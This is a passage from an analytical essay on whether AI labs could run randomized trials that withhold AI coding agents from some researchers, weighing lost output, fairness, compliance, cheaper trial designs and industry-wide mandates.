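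There is much less evidence on resignations. METR's developers could decline to take part without losing their jobs, and Microsoft never told its control group that a trial was under way. A lab can at least work out how many resignations would matter. With m = 2, a lab that holds out 100 researchers for three months loses 150 researcher-months of output. If replacing someone takes six months, five resignations would add 30 researcher-months to that loss, and 25 would double it. The lab would probably worry more about who left than how many, because its best researchers can easily find work at a competitor.

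### The fairness of withholding a helpful tool

Doctors generally accept a randomized trial when experts are unsure which treatment is better. A lab would struggle to meet that standard if nearly everyone there believes that AI helps. How much it helps is still uncertain, but a researcher may see no reason to give up a useful tool so that the company can estimate the benefit more precisely.

But a shared belief can be wrong. In METR's first trial, developers felt faster with AI tools while working more slowly. A patient in a medical trial's control group may lose their health, while a researcher without the tools mainly loses output that belongs to the employer. The researcher personally risks a weaker record at the next promotion, but the lab can reduce that risk by ignoring the trial months for everyone.

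Swapping the groups halfway through would be fairer still, because everyone would spend the same amount of time without AI. It would also let the lab compare each researcher's work with and without AI. But people who start with AI would take their agents' code and results into the second half, which would make working without AI look easier than it is.

Voluntary consent is harder to get when the employer is the one asking. A researcher may say yes to please a manager and then quietly use a chatbot. If an outside evaluator collected the answers and never told the lab who had declined, fewer people would join against their will, and those who joined would probably follow the rules more closely.

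### Why a lab might refuse

A competitor that runs no trial keeps the few days of progress that the lab would lose. The lab would also have to repeat the measurement because AI tools change so quickly. Ruben Bloom wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that anyone still citing METR's first result three months later would be making a mistake. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that researchers can rerun a benchmark on each new model but have to recruit a new group of people for an uplift study. A permanent holdout group of 10% would lose the lab about 18 days of output a year at m = 2.

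Dependence on agents may be a bigger obstacle. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said that some of the strongest engineers he has met are "handing over almost all their coding to AI". At Google, AI generates half of new code. A researcher who lost access to agents at such a company would inherit agent-written code that perhaps no colleague knew well. They would have to learn how it worked before changing it, so their output might fall well below 1/m at first.

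Comparing people with and without AI may also become less meaningful. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. If agents choose and run experiments by themselves, taking AI away from a few people won't show what the agents contribute.

Managers might also dislike the result either way. A small effect would embarrass a company that sells coding agents, and a large one could trigger a safety threshold. Chan and colleagues warn of a similar problem with trials that compare people, AI and mixed teams, where some results could undermine companies' marketing and others could raise public fears about unemployment or uncontrolled AI progress.

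Kwa estimates that a lab's research doubles in speed when its researchers work about 3.5 times as fast. A trial that found researchers working four times as fast would therefore have left Anthropic and METR less room to disagree about the August risk report. This reason for refusing a trial is now weaker at Anthropic, which has announced that it meets its acceleration threshold, but it still applies to labs that have made no such announcement.

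Secrecy is another possible obstacle, and it was Anthropic's reason for redacting much of METR's evidence. A breakdown of the results by type of work could show competitors where to use agents first, though a single overall percentage would reveal little. The lab would want that breakdown more than anyone, so it might run the trial and publish only the overall percentage.

Even people who want better measurement mostly ask for something easier than a holdout group. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, and none involves withholding AI from a lab's researchers in their normal work. The closest metric is a trial on set research tasks, which they rate as moderately feasible but expensive because it requires skilled participants. They recommend that companies start with benchmarks and staff surveys. Redwood Research asked Anthropic to clarify its staff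 survey and suggested that a third party interview employees and managers. METR also recommends surveys, preferably of managers and productivity researchers, because they are cheap and easy to run inside a company.

### Why a lab might agree

Technology companies already withhold new features from some users to measure what the features add, but they often stop once a feature seems to work. *The Missing Arm* (2026), a blog post about testing AI products, describes a typical case. A company gives an AI feature to half its users and sees engagement rise by 4%. From then on, it only compares new versions with old ones. Eighteen months later, nobody knows whether the 4% gain still holds. When someone suggests a holdout group, a product manager objects that it would sacrifice revenue.

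AI labs could make the same objection with more justification. A company that withholds a feature worth 4% from 1% of its users loses about 0.04% of their engagement. A lab that holds out 10% of its researchers at m = 2 loses 5% of its output, about 130 times as much. A company with ten million users still has 100,000 people in a 1% holdout, but a lab with 1,000 researchers would have only ten, too few for a useful comparison. Researchers would also know they were being denied the tools, whereas users rarely know that a feature is being withheld.

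Large technology companies already restrict their own employees' use of AI when they have a business reason. Kobie (2026) reports in *Our most prolific engineers have demonstrated that neither the developer role* that Amazon told engineers not every task needs AI, after a surge in the company's use of tokens, the units of text that models process and companies pay for. Hale (2026) reports in *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* that the two companies wanted to rely less on outside AI. In both cases employees could still use AI, so their willingness to comply shows little about how they would react to a complete ban. But the examples suggest that managers will risk annoying their staff to save money or depend less on a competitor.

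A good measurement could also save a lab a lot of money. Suppose a lab uses a fifth of its research computers to run coding agents instead of experiments. In the model Tadepalli uses, losing 20% of experimental compute slows research by about 10%, and the agents make up for this only if they multiply researchers' output by at least 1.2. If they double it, research goes about 32% faster than it would without agents. A lab that can't tell whether the factor is 1.2 or 2 doesn't know whether running agents on those computers speeds up its research at all. Finding out would delay its research by a few days.

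That argument has a gap, because labs are more likely to be deciding whether to spend 20% more on agents, and few are considering giving them up entirely. The average effect of all AI use doesn't show whether the extra spending is worthwhile, because the first hour of an agent's help each day may be worth far more than the tenth. Randomly giving some teams a smaller token budget would measure the value of extra spending better, and nobody would have to work without AI.

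A trial could also let a lab rehearse for suddenly losing a model, as Fable 5's users did in June 2026, or for having to switch off one of its own because it misbehaved. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who leave their work to AI may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find its errors. Occasional work without AI would help preserve that knowledge and show the lab which jobs its staff can no longer do without AI.

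These benefits probably aren't enough to make a lab accept a three-month control group, drawn at random from all its teams, that works without AI. The lab could tolerate the lost output, but it would have to risk delaying its next model, and many of the people it chose would refuse or use AI anyway. A lab is more likely to accept a design that avoids those two problems, even if it learns less from the experiment.

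### Cheaper designs

| Design | Output lost at m = 2 | Likely compliance | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of researchers without AI for three months | 4.6 days | Poor without monitoring | Effect of all AI tools on compliers |
| 10% of researchers without AI for two weeks | 0.7 days | Better | Effect of all AI tools on work that can't wait |
| Paid volunteers, 2% of researchers for three months | 0.9 days, plus payments | Good | Effect of all AI tools on volunteers |
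| New model given out in random order | None, if some people have to wait anyway | Good before public release | Gain over the previous model |
| Random limits on AI use | Depends on the limit | Good, since software can enforce it | Value of additional use |
| Unplanned outage | No extra loss | Good, unless people switch to another tool | Short-term effect of losing one tool |

A lab would lose little output from short AI-free periods because the loss depends on total researcher-time without AI. Having every researcher work without AI one day in ten would reduce output as much as holding out 10% of them throughout. But the estimate would be more precise, because each researcher's work with AI could be compared with their own work without it. Most people could put up with a day without AI, and few would resign over it.

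But people can easily plan around a single day. Suppose a researcher spends four days a week coding, which AI makes twice as fast, and one day reading papers without AI. If they know that Wednesday will be AI-free, they read on Wednesday and lose nothing. This would show that one AI-free day a week is harmless, but not that AI adds nothing. In a whole week without AI, the researcher would get only half as much coding done.

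Longer blocks without AI make it harder to postpone work. Over two weeks, most people would have to do some of the work they normally use AI for, but they could still put off the largest jobs. Two weeks is also too short to see whether an idea works out, so the lab could measure how quickly people write and test code but would learn little about the quality of their research.

Paid volunteers would comply better because they choose to take part. A lab could assign them at random to lose or keep AI, which would make the comparison sound, but the results would cover only people willing to give up AI for the money. METR's experience paying $50 an hour suggests that the keenest users wouldn't volunteer. A lab could pay much more, but money wouldn't fully compensate someone who feared missing a deadline or losing credit for a discovery.

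Giving out a new model in random order works like the phased rollouts described earlier. It doesn't reduce output when the lab lacks the computing power to serve everyone at once, but creating a delay just for the trial does. METR's pilot found a speed-up of 1.8 from a newer model. If a lab made half its researchers wait two weeks for a gain of that size, it would lose 0.5 × (1 − 1/1.8), or 22%, of its output during the wait, about three days' worth. That is more than it would lose with a small no-AI control group, although researchers would probably mind the delay less.

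A lab can study unplanned outages without anyone having to approve a holdout group. When an agent fails for an afternoon, the lab can see what happens to merged code and completed experiments. But researchers may take a break or catch up on meetings, and do the coding the next morning. If everyone loses access at once, the lab also has no comparison group for the same period. An outage that affects only some teams is more useful, if the fault had nothing to do with their workload. If the system fails because one team is running too many agents, that team loses access when it is busiest.

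A lab could also let all its researchers keep using AI and analyse records of their work with agents. In the study of Claude Code transcripts mentioned earlier, METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to about 13. This method doesn't reduce research output, but the lab would still rely on a model's estimates for work that nobody did by hand. It could help check those estimates by choosing tasks at random and timing people doing them on a few AI-free days.

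### If every lab had to take part

A lab that fears falling behind might accept a holdout group if its competitors had to run one too. Some executives already want everyone to slow down together. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei published an essay on 12 September asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. An executive with that view has little reason to object to losing a few days of progress if every competitor loses them too.

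The same rule would slow some labs more than others, however. If each lab had to withhold AI from 10% of its researchers for three months, a lab where AI doubles output would lose 4.6 days of progress, and a competitor where it adds only 20% would lose 1.5. The first lab would still fall about three days behind, so the rule would remove only about a third of the disadvantage of running a holdout alone. Neither lab would fall behind the other only if both benefited equally from AI. Labs in countries without the rule would lose no time.

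Small labs would object that a control group takes up too much of their staff, because a trial needs roughly the same number of people wherever it takes place. A control group of 50 is 1% of a lab with 5,000 researchers but 10% of a lab with 500. Several small labs could follow the same plan and pool their results, but they would learn only the average effect across the labs.

A lab that takes part unwillingly could also make the result meaningless. It could enter teams that hardly use AI, or ignore cheating in the control group, and then report a reassuringly small effect. To prevent this, an outside evaluator would have to run the lottery and see the usage logs. The US government seems unlikely to require this soon. Chan and Huamani report that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety.

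Confidential reporting might make labs more willing to cooperate. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting systems, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals, for measures such as how companies divide their computing power. They don't propose this for trials, but labs could report trial results in the same way. However, an average can hide the lab that matters most. If AI multiplies researchers' output by 1.5 at five labs and by 4 at a sixth, the average is about 1.9, even though the sixth lab has passed the factor of 3.5 at which Kwa expects research to go twice as fast. The evaluator or the government would therefore need to see each lab's own figure.

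Labs could share the cost with less disruption by agreeing on a common set of research tasks. Paskov and colleagues report that practitioners they interviewed suggested that groups of organisations build such collections together, and argue that public and philanthropic funders are well placed to pay for studies that no single organisation has a reason to run. Hired engineers could do the tasks with and without AI, so no lab would have to slow its own research. But the engineers would work outside the labs' codebases and, unless the labs gave them access to unreleased models, with weaker AI than the labs' researchers use.
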